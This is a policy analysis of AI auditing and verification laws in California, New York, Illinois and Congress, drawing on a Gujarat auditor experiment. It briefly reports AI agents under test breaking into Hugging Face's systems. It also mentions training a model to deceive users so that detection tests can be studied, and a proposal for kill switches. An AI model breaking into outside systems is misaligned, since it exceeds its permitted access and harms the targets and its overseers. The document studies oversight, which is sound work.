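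The process for choosing users and projects would therefore have to keep out dangerous work. Reviewers could ask for a description of each project before granting access, then compare it with how the researcher uses the chips. A determined person could still rent eight chips elsewhere for a few hundred dollars, so a public cluster would add little to what such a person can already do. The review would matter more for projects that need hundreds of chips.

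### Safety research and competition

For safety research, the cluster's main benefit would be letting academics work without a developer's permission or money. They could repeat a company's experiments on models with published weights, or train a small model to deceive its users and see whether the usual tests detect it. Auditors might use the cluster too.

But computing power does not give researchers access to a company's unpublished weights. Outsiders usually test a closed model by sending it questions over the internet. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer decides how much they can see. GovOps' plan for independent testing would therefore also need rules on access to closed models, or researchers would be limited to open ones.

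CalCompute is only a partial answer to the charge that regulation favors incumbents. The UC CalCompute Coalition argues that compute is essential infrastructure and that California needs a public alternative to the large cloud companies. A cluster of 2,000 chips could substantially help a start-up that needs 50 of them for three months, but not a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI. The entire cluster would take years to complete one training run at the threshold, and a successful company needs many more chips to serve its customers.

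Safety researchers and start-ups would also compete for the same chips. Start-ups want dependable access and may need to keep their work secret, while safety research benefits the public most when the results are published. SB 53 gives neither group priority, and the consortium's report would have to recommend how to choose between them.

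## Independent audits, dropped in 2025 and enacted in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, three frontier AI bills in California and New York included requirements for independent audits. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and legislators removed the audit requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing the bills. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact an audit requirement, using much of the wording that New York had dropped a year earlier.

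### California's two attempts

The final text of SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of whether developers met all their duties under the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards. The public would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full versions.

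The committee added an audit clause to SB 53 on July 16, 2025, citing the June report of Newsom's working group. The working group had recommended outside assessment, but it mostly had evaluations in mind. It pointed out that thousands of people are willing to test models for risks, and that they are more diverse than a developer's staff and have no commercial ties to the developer. In an audit, one firm examines one company's records, so it doesn't provide the same number or diversity of assessors. The committee's own argument suited audits better. It said the public should not rely on developers to assess themselves, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams.

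The July draft would have required each large developer to hire an auditor at least once a year from January 1, 2030. The auditor would have had to report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for the auditor to tell. The auditing team would have needed an expert in corporate compliance and an expert in AI model safety.

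Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The public would not have learned which company had failed, because the draft exempted these summaries from public records requests and allowed the Attorney General to publish only anonymized, combined information about them.

The committee chose 2030 because people doubted that enough qualified auditors existed. In comments on the working group's draft report, they described an immature field with no agreed evaluation standards, in which assessors struggled to get access to models. The committee thought that government should help create a market for auditors, and that a distant start date would give that market time to grow.

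The legislature removed the audit clause before passing SB 53 in September 2025. The shortage of auditors cannot fully explain the removal, since the draft already gave the auditing market more than four years to develop.

### When the RAISE Act lost its audit clause

Accounts differ on whether New York's RAISE Act still required audits when the legislature passed it in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the requirements of the bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. The California committee made the same claim in July. But MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that recent amendments had removed the audit requirement.

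The successive printed versions of the bill show that MultiState was right.

| Version | Yearly audit | Protocol specific enough for an outsider to check |
|---|---|---|
| S. 6953, March 27, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| S. 6953-A | Yes, judging by a summary of the matching Assembly bill | Yes |
| S. 6953-B, passed in June 2025 | No | No |

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had a full audit clause. Digital Policy Alert still lists independent audits in its summary of A. 6453-A, the Assembly's counterpart to the second version. The third version, the Senate's 6953-B, has no audit clause, and when legislators later rewrote the law, they identified 6953-B and its Assembly counterpart as the text they were replacing. The audit clause therefore disappeared between the second and third versions, before the bill passed. The California committee's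 mistake can be traced to the second version, which the committee's footnote links to.

MultiState reported concerns about the cost and effectiveness of the audits. The amendments also changed how the state would calculate penalties. Under the first version, developers had to report their total compute cost with each year's audit, and the maximum penalty for a first violation was 5 percent of that total. The version that passed set the maximum at $10 million. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on compute, the maximum fell from $50 million to $10 million.

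The rewritten law did not bring the audits back. MultiState predicted in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that safety advocates would try again. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had introduced the RAISE Act, proposed a separate bill on third-party verification. Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

### What Illinois requires

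The bill that passed the first chamber of the Illinois General Assembly describes the audit in detail. Two summaries of the signed act, one by Levi and colleagues and one by Cooley, another law firm, match that description on the main points.

Only large frontier developers need an audit. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If a company's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would qualify on January 1, 2029, and the duty would begin on April 1. The bill sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after the duty begins.

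The auditor checks compliance with one section of the bill. That section's duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements resemble California's. The section also requires the developer to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections of the act. On a plain reading, the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported an incident within 72 hours or punished an employee for speaking up. But both law firms describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, so developers and auditors may disagree about its scope.

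The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Those standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, but not how to judge a test for biological risk.

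The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything published under the act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality, and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. Strict limits on notes could make it hard for the auditor to document how it reached its conclusions. The clause does not mention staff interviews or the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material.

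The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them the power to act. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had an almost identical requirement for internal controls. Illinois added a list of the auditing staff, a disclosure of conflicts of interest, and an account of the methods and information used, which help readers judge how thorough the audit was. But that version of the RAISE Act would have required the auditor to report any noncompliance it identified, while Illinois requires it to report only material deviations.

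The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years.

The Illinois bill does not make clear whether state officials can insist on seeing the unredacted report, a right that the first version of the RAISE Act gave New York's Attorney General. Officials can request the report, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public copy. However, another clause exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

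A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of that amount. The same maximums apply if a developer breaks its own framework, so an auditor's findings could lead to a penalty. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal rule instead, but only if the rule's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

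| | RAISE Act, first version (March 2025) | SB 53 draft (July 2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | 90 days after enactment | 2030 | 2028 |
| Rule against vague promises | Outsiders must be able to check the protocol | Auditor must report unclear parts | None |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Anonymized, combined information | Summary and redacted report |
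| What the Attorney General sees | Full report on request | Summary | Redacted report, access to the full one unclear |
| Maximum penalty for a developer's first violation | 5 percent of compute cost | $10,000 to $1 million, depending on seriousness | $1 million |
| Penalty for auditors | None | Up to $10,000 | None |

### A vague promise and a measurable one

An Illinois auditor checks what a company did against the law and the company's own framework, so the findings depend heavily on how the company wrote that framework. If two developers make different promises about biological weapons, an auditor would hold each to its own promises.

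The first developer promises to "apply appropriate safeguards before releasing any model that could pose a serious biological risk". The second promises that, before each release, outside specialists will spend at least 200 hours making 1,000 attempts to get past the model's safeguards. It also promises not to release the model if more than five attempts succeed.

The auditor asks each company for its test records. The table shows what the auditor could conclude if each company made 1,000 attempts and then released its model.

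| What the records show | Vague promise | Measurable promise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hours of testing, 3 successful attempts | Probably kept | Kept |
| 140 hours of testing, 3 successful attempts | Probably kept | Broken, because testing was 60 hours short |
| 200 hours of testing, 8 successful attempts | Probably kept | Broken, because the company should not have released the model |

The auditor can hardly say that the first developer broke its promise, because the promise sets no minimum amount of testing and no maximum number of successes. If the developer did some testing and installed some safeguards, it can argue that they were appropriate.

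The second developer can keep its promise and still release a dangerous model. Three successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 0.3 percent. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that a criminal gets past the safeguards at least once in 500 attempts is:

1 − 0.997^500 = about 0.78, or 78 percent

The test result is also an estimate. With three successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.06 to 0.9 percent, so it could be well above the developer's limit of 0.5 percent. The auditor could correctly report that the developer kept its promise, and the law would not require the auditor to say whether the promise was strict enough.

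Among the earlier bills, SB 53's draft would have required the auditor to report vague promises. The first version of the RAISE Act required a protocol detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and the New York State Senate kept that requirement in the second version. Illinois adopted neither approach. An auditor there could still recommend clearer wording and would have to report a framework that left out any of the ten required topics. One of those topics is the thresholds for identifying dangerous models, but the law does not specify what they should be.

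Audits may even encourage vague promises. The second developer made a measurable promise, so it has more ways to fail than the first, and its failures would appear in a published report. It could switch to the first developer's vague promise, although it would have to publish and justify the change.

New York's first version also went further by requiring appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and prohibiting the release of a model that would create such a risk. An auditor checking compliance would have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, even if the company's protocol was weak. That audit would have been more useful to the public but harder to carry out, because experts may disagree about which risks are unreasonable.

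Audits are better at establishing facts that a company could otherwise keep private, such as whether its published test results match its internal ones. But a yearly audit might have come too late in the earlier power grid example, because a model released just after one audit could be in use for a year before the next. The version of SB 1047 that left committee in June 2024 avoided this delay by requiring an auditor's certificate before release.

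### Access and levels of assurance

An auditor's access limits what it can conclude. It can confirm from dated records and computer logs that a company ran a test. To check whether the reported result is right, it may need to rerun the test, sometimes on a version of the model without safeguards. Studying how the model produces a dangerous answer requires access to its weights. An auditor that suspects the company is hiding something needs evidence the company did not select, for instance from private interviews with employees.

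Financial auditors also distinguish between levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do relatively little checking and report that they found no sign of a serious problem. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that the accounts are sound. The Illinois bill does not specify a level for AI audits. One auditor could spend two weeks reading documents, another could spend six months repeating tests, and both could report that the developer substantially complied. Readers would have to compare the auditors' descriptions of their methods to tell the two audits apart.

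In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-level scale made for AI companies, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They want auditors to have deep but secure access to companies' unpublished information, and to assess a company's practices against outside standards as well as its own claims. An Illinois audit would be narrower because it tests compliance with the act and the company's framework.

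The proposal's authors come from many organizations, including universities, the product testing company UL Solutions, and the AI model testers METR and Apollo Research. Some of these organizations could gain work or influence if governments required more auditing. That is not a reason to reject the proposal, but someone without that interest should estimate the cost of the higher levels. According to the paper, most of its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

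Outside assessors currently depend heavily on the developer's permission. When they test a model before release, the developer usually decides when they get it, which version they test and how much they may publish. SB 53's July 2025 draft would have made developers disclose more about these arrangements:

- how long outside assessors had access before release, and how much access they had
- whether they were independent
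- what limits the developer placed on their work
- what limits it placed on their freedom to tell the public or the government what they found.

Under the final California law and the Illinois law, large developers need only disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could report that an outside group helped test a model without saying whether the group had the model for two days or two months.

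The European Union relies more on evaluations of the model than on audits of the company. Under its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A European evaluator might discover a dangerous ability that the developer's framework never mentioned, while an Illinois auditor might not look for that ability but could discover that the developer had skipped its own tests. The EU's AI Act generally treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, a tenth of the American threshold. Cooley also compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms and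 search engines.

### Cost, legal exposure and the benefits to developers

Andreessen Horowitz called SB 1047's audits a burden in 2024, and concerns about New York's bill were also partly about cost. No frontier developer has yet completed an audit under the Illinois law, so the cost of one is unknown. It would matter most to companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold. For example, a $5 million audit would cost a company at the threshold 1 percent of its annual revenue, but a company with $10 billion in revenue only 0.05 percent.

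Illinois also gave the market much less time to prepare than California had planned. Its audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the act, while California's would have begun more than four years after SB 53's July draft. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would give auditors practice and could reveal gaps in developers' records.

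In 2024, Anthropic worried that auditors would bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. That concern applies much less to the Illinois law, which has no duty of reasonable care for auditors to judge. The law requires a narrower judgment from them, which also means a weak framework can pass.

Cooley warns developers that audit reports could show regulators unresolved risks or gaps between a company's policies and its practices. The findings could also become evidence in lawsuits, so the firm advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. For the public, exposing such gaps is a reason to have audits. But companies that fear lawsuits may write fewer candid documents about their models' risks, leaving auditors less to examine.

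Developers might also benefit from audits. Newsom's working group argued that companies that can show they follow good practices may reduce their exposure to liability. It also expected public verification to reward careful companies and put pressure on careless ones. Cooley adds that an audit can reassure customers and investors, and find weaknesses before they lead to enforcement or a lawsuit. Most of these benefits depend on readers being able to tell a careful company from a careless one. In Illinois, they would have to read the company's framework as well as the audit report, because the report may not show how strict the company's promises were.

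## Who may audit and what an audit earns: California and Congress in 2026

Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The payment cannot depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire another firm the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. In 2026 California and Congress both considered who should be allowed to audit AI developers, and California also decided how much an audit should help a developer that is sued.

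AI companies have undergone too few compulsory audits for anyone to know how serious this conflict of interest is, but researchers have measured it in an experiment with factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

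Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

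1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900 at the time.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

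Under the old system, factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reported readings with a second team's. The percentages in the table are calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

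| | Repeat readings within the legal limit | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

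Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had used such penalties in the year before the experiment, when it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories.

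The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. For instance, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of the readings. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

AI audits differ from factory emissions audits in two ways. A second team can check a factory audit by measuring the smoke again, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate. There are also very few large frontier developers, so each client is more valuable to an auditor. An auditor with 40 equal clients loses 2.5 percent of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with four loses 25 percent.

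### California's registry of auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who sells one. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, from January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. This means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor describes its services, certifications and standard procedures, and lists the California laws under which it conducts audits. It must also follow several rules on independence:

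- It may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months.

The report must cover the audit's scope and limitations, the results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The auditor must keep its reports and documents for at least ten years. GovOps can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

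Like the rules that failed in Gujarat, these rules address an auditor's other ties to its client but let the client choose and pay the auditor. Losing registration would be a serious threat, since a firm could then sell no covered audits in the state, but a regulator has little chance of discovering false audits unless it repeats some of the auditors' work. Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify auditors, yet it considered their reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

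It is also unclear which audits AB 1405 covers. SB 53 requires none, and the compulsory audits that begin in 2028 test compliance with Illinois law. The legislature probably meant to cover only audits under California law, since auditors have to list the California laws they work under. But an Illinois audit examines whether a company follows its safety framework, which SB 53 also requires it to do, so a cautious auditor in San Francisco would register.

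### Designated verifiers under SB 813

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an independent verification organization (IVO) as an auditor that GovOps has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. GovOps must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also develop suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor records.

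Each IVO must report every year to GovOps and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so GovOps could learn a lot about how an IVO works without learning whether its conclusions are right.

The law expressly allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But in the Gujarat experiment, when factories could shop for auditors, the market rate fell below the cost of doing an audit. GovOps might guard against this by reading "reasonable" to mean enough to pay for the tests the auditor is supposed to run.

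BSA, a software trade group, objected that lawmakers should decide whether and where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organizations that might perform it. It also worried that the state would favor particular methods too early, and that people would come to expect a state-designated IVO even where another form of accountability made more sense. The first objection is weaker now that Illinois has decided to require audits, which someone will have to carry out. Designating qualified auditors in advance could also ease the shortage that worried California legislators in 2025. The worry about methods is stronger because, although GovOps must review its criteria regularly, auditors who have built their business around the first version may resist changes.

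### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

An early version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary of that version, describes private bodies that would have certified AI systems and a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. A court accepts a presumption until the other side disproves it, so an injured person would have started the case at a disadvantage.

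By January 2026 the bill had changed considerably, and the version in Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission within GovOps. The final law has neither the commission nor the presumption. If somebody claims that an AI model caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by GovOps is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

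The analysis on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and injured patients sue the developer for negligence. The developer could present a favorable audit as evidence that it had been careful. The patients could reply that the auditor had not tested the safeguard that failed, and the jury would weigh both arguments.

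An audit could also hurt the developer, because the clause refers to the fact that someone performed an audit and doesn't require a good result. If the auditor had warned about the safeguard and the company did nothing, the patients would want the jury to read the report. A court would probably consider such evidence relevant even without the clause, so SB 813 may change little in practice, though it does prevent a developer from arguing that an audit settles the case.

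The weaker reward has one advantage. Suppose a developer faces a claim for $500 million, and a presumption would reduce its chance of losing from 40 percent to 20 percent:

$500 million × (0.40 − 0.20) = $100 million

A favorable certificate would then be worth 20 times the fee for a $5 million audit, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the signed law, a favorable report is worth less, so developers have less reason to shop for one. The disadvantage is that they also have less reason to volunteer for an audit.

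### The September executive order

On September 18, nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. GovOps must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives December 1, 2027, as the deadline for the main work on the registry of auditors. (The analysis on Mondaq gives that date in its list of deadlines, but May 1 elsewhere.)

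The order also asked state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by November 16. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals they had to consider:

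- requiring frontier developers to have an IVO on site, conducting regular audits and evaluations
- requiring verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments under standards that an IVO considers adequate
- advancing a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly verifying that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control without injury, as in the Hugging Face attack.

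The last proposal responds to a gap in SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because of SB 53's injury condition, a developer might not have to report such an attack to the state.

An IVO on site could catch a skipped test before a model's release, instead of months later in a yearly audit. It would also see more of the developer's work than an outside visitor would. But people who work inside a company every day may start to see its problems as their own. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. If California adopts the proposal, it could reduce this risk by choosing the IVO itself and rotating the staff. The published descriptions of the order do not make clear who would choose the IVO.

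The kill switch needs a definition before anyone can verify it. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the idea revisits SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom acknowledging that the term now means "a lot of things, depending on who you talk to". An IVO could test whether a developer can stop every copy of a model on its own servers within an hour, but it could not verify a switch for copies that other people have downloaded, because the developer doesn't control those.

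### Two examinations under the FRONTIER Act

Several federal proposals circulated in 2026, including a June draft called the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Anthropic and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an audit and very large ones to undergo a second, more demanding examination.

**The yearly audit.** Within a year of the bill's enactment, every large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with its own safety framework. Much of this matches the Illinois law. The developer picks and pays the auditor, who needs relevant experience but no license. The U.S. House text would also give the auditor a right of access to staff and systems, which the Illinois clause does not mention.

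The developer would publish a redacted report and send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so at least one official could see what the developer had removed. If the developer had broken its own framework, the penalty would be up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

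**Verification of the largest developers.** A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary, starting within a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

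The bill does not prescribe a method for this comparison. Suppose an IVO tries to make it in dollars for a model that brings $2 billion in benefits a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The result depends almost entirely on the probability of the disaster:

1 in 10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

1 in 100 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The model passes easily in the first case and fails badly in the second. An IVO may have no reliable way to tell which estimate is more accurate, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions. The test also adds up benefits and losses regardless of who receives them, though a company and its customers may get most of the benefits while strangers bear most of the risk.

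A vague standard makes it easier to find a lenient verifier, and the developer would still choose its own IVO. But the bill has several safeguards that the California laws lack:

- The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which makes it harder for the developer to press for changes before officials see it.
- Any material limits on the IVO's access must appear in the report.
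- The Under Secretary can order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate the findings.
- An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified fails to meet the standard.

The last rule has an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, if the developer failed to carry it out. This exception comes closest to the accuracy payments in Gujarat, because an IVO that wants to protect its license has a reason to report problems. The repeat assessments also resemble Gujarat's repeat readings, but the bill sets no minimum number, and the Under Secretary could ask the same IVO to do them. Without regular checks by someone else, a verifier's mistake might go unnoticed until a disaster happened.

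The IVO would be almost immune from lawsuits over a disaster. People could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so carelessness alone would not make the IVO liable. One practical argument for this immunity is that a small organization could hardly insure itself against a catastrophe and might otherwise refuse the work. But the immunity leaves the threat of losing its license as the IVO's main reason to be careful. Developers would receive no such immunity, even after a favorable assessment.

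If the report describes a problem, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about it. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

The bill does not directly require a developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer could reply honestly that it plans to do nothing, and the IVO could answer that this is inadequate. The Under Secretary could write regulations that require corrective action in some circumstances. Without them, the developer would have met its reporting duties while continuing to run a model that the IVO considered unsafe.

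### Emergency orders

The federal bill has a separate process for imminent catastrophic risks. An IVO that discovers one must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a written finding. The developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Until the Secretary made the order final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days on the judgment of a single department, which would also hear any objections.

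The bill also limits this broad power. The Secretary must prove at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order, and must notify Congress within three days of issuing it. The procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to punish an unfriendly AI company could not cite such a risk to shut down its models by another route.

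Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to ten years in prison. A developer just above the very large threshold takes in $5 billion over 36 months, an average of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum daily fine would be more than twice its daily revenue. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and acted with the developer, which might include a compute provider that kept the model running.

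### How the schemes compare

The table compares the California and federal schemes with the system that worked in Gujarat.

| Scheme | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses it | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers pick at random, central pool pays | State regulator certifies it | Regulator and factory | Regulator can fine or close the factory |
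| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Company | GovOps registers it and can designate it as an IVO | Company, with no publication duty in the published accounts | No automatic penalty, possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Nobody | Under Secretary in full, public with redactions | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer | Under Secretary | Federal officials in full, public with redactions | Recommendations, or an emergency order if the danger is imminent |

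None of the AI schemes adopts random assignment or central payment, the first two parts of Gujarat's reform. Central payment would be easy to add to the federal bill, which already charges large developers a fee to fund a public register of their names. A larger fee could also pay for their audits. If ten developers needed audits at $5 million each, the fees would have to cover $50 million a year. Random assignment would be harder while few organizations are qualified, since a lottery could send an expert on cyberattacks to judge biological risks. The government could instead choose from the organizations with the right expertise.

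Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made a looser commitment at the White House on September 29. Their accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignores its auditor risks its reputation but no legal penalty. The accord might still give auditors useful experience before 2028.

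### The argument over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would set federal rules and preempt state rules on the same subjects. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors matched the preempted subjects to the functions the bill would give the federal government.

The case for preemption is strongest where state rules overlap. A developer releases the same model in every state, but has longer to report most critical incidents in California than in New York and Illinois. If ten states each required a separate audit, the few qualified auditors would spend much of their time repeating one another's work. Federal officials also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state agency lacks. In exchange for giving up their own rules, states would gain a role in enforcing the federal ones. A state attorney general who opted in would receive reports and could sue for the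 federal penalties, unless the federal government had already sued over the same violation.

Newsom wants federal rules too, but "as a floor" that states could add to. His office had already argued in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025) that an executive order Trump signed in December 2025 threatened state laws protecting the public. Only Congress can write the kind of preemption in the FRONTIER Act, and three gaps in that bill's text support Newsom's side.

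The first is a gap in time. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would apparently apply from enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules immediately, while the federal duty might not begin until March 2028.

The clause would also protect companies from state duties that have no federal equivalent. A frontier developer with $40 million in revenue over three years would be too small for the federal audit, however dangerous its model. Illinois could not require an audit either, even if it later lowered its revenue threshold to cover that developer. Since the federal thresholds could only rise, more companies could avoid both federal and state audits over time.

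Finally, Congress would lose a source of evidence about which rules work. The federal bill's audit clause closely resembles the one in Illinois, which the state could not have enacted if the preemption clause had applied in 2025.

Congress could address some of these objections without giving up on preemption. It could delay preemption until the federal duties begin, and limit it to developers that have a comparable federal duty. Uniformity is a good reason to spare a company two conflicting audits, but a weak reason to exempt it from the only audit it would face.

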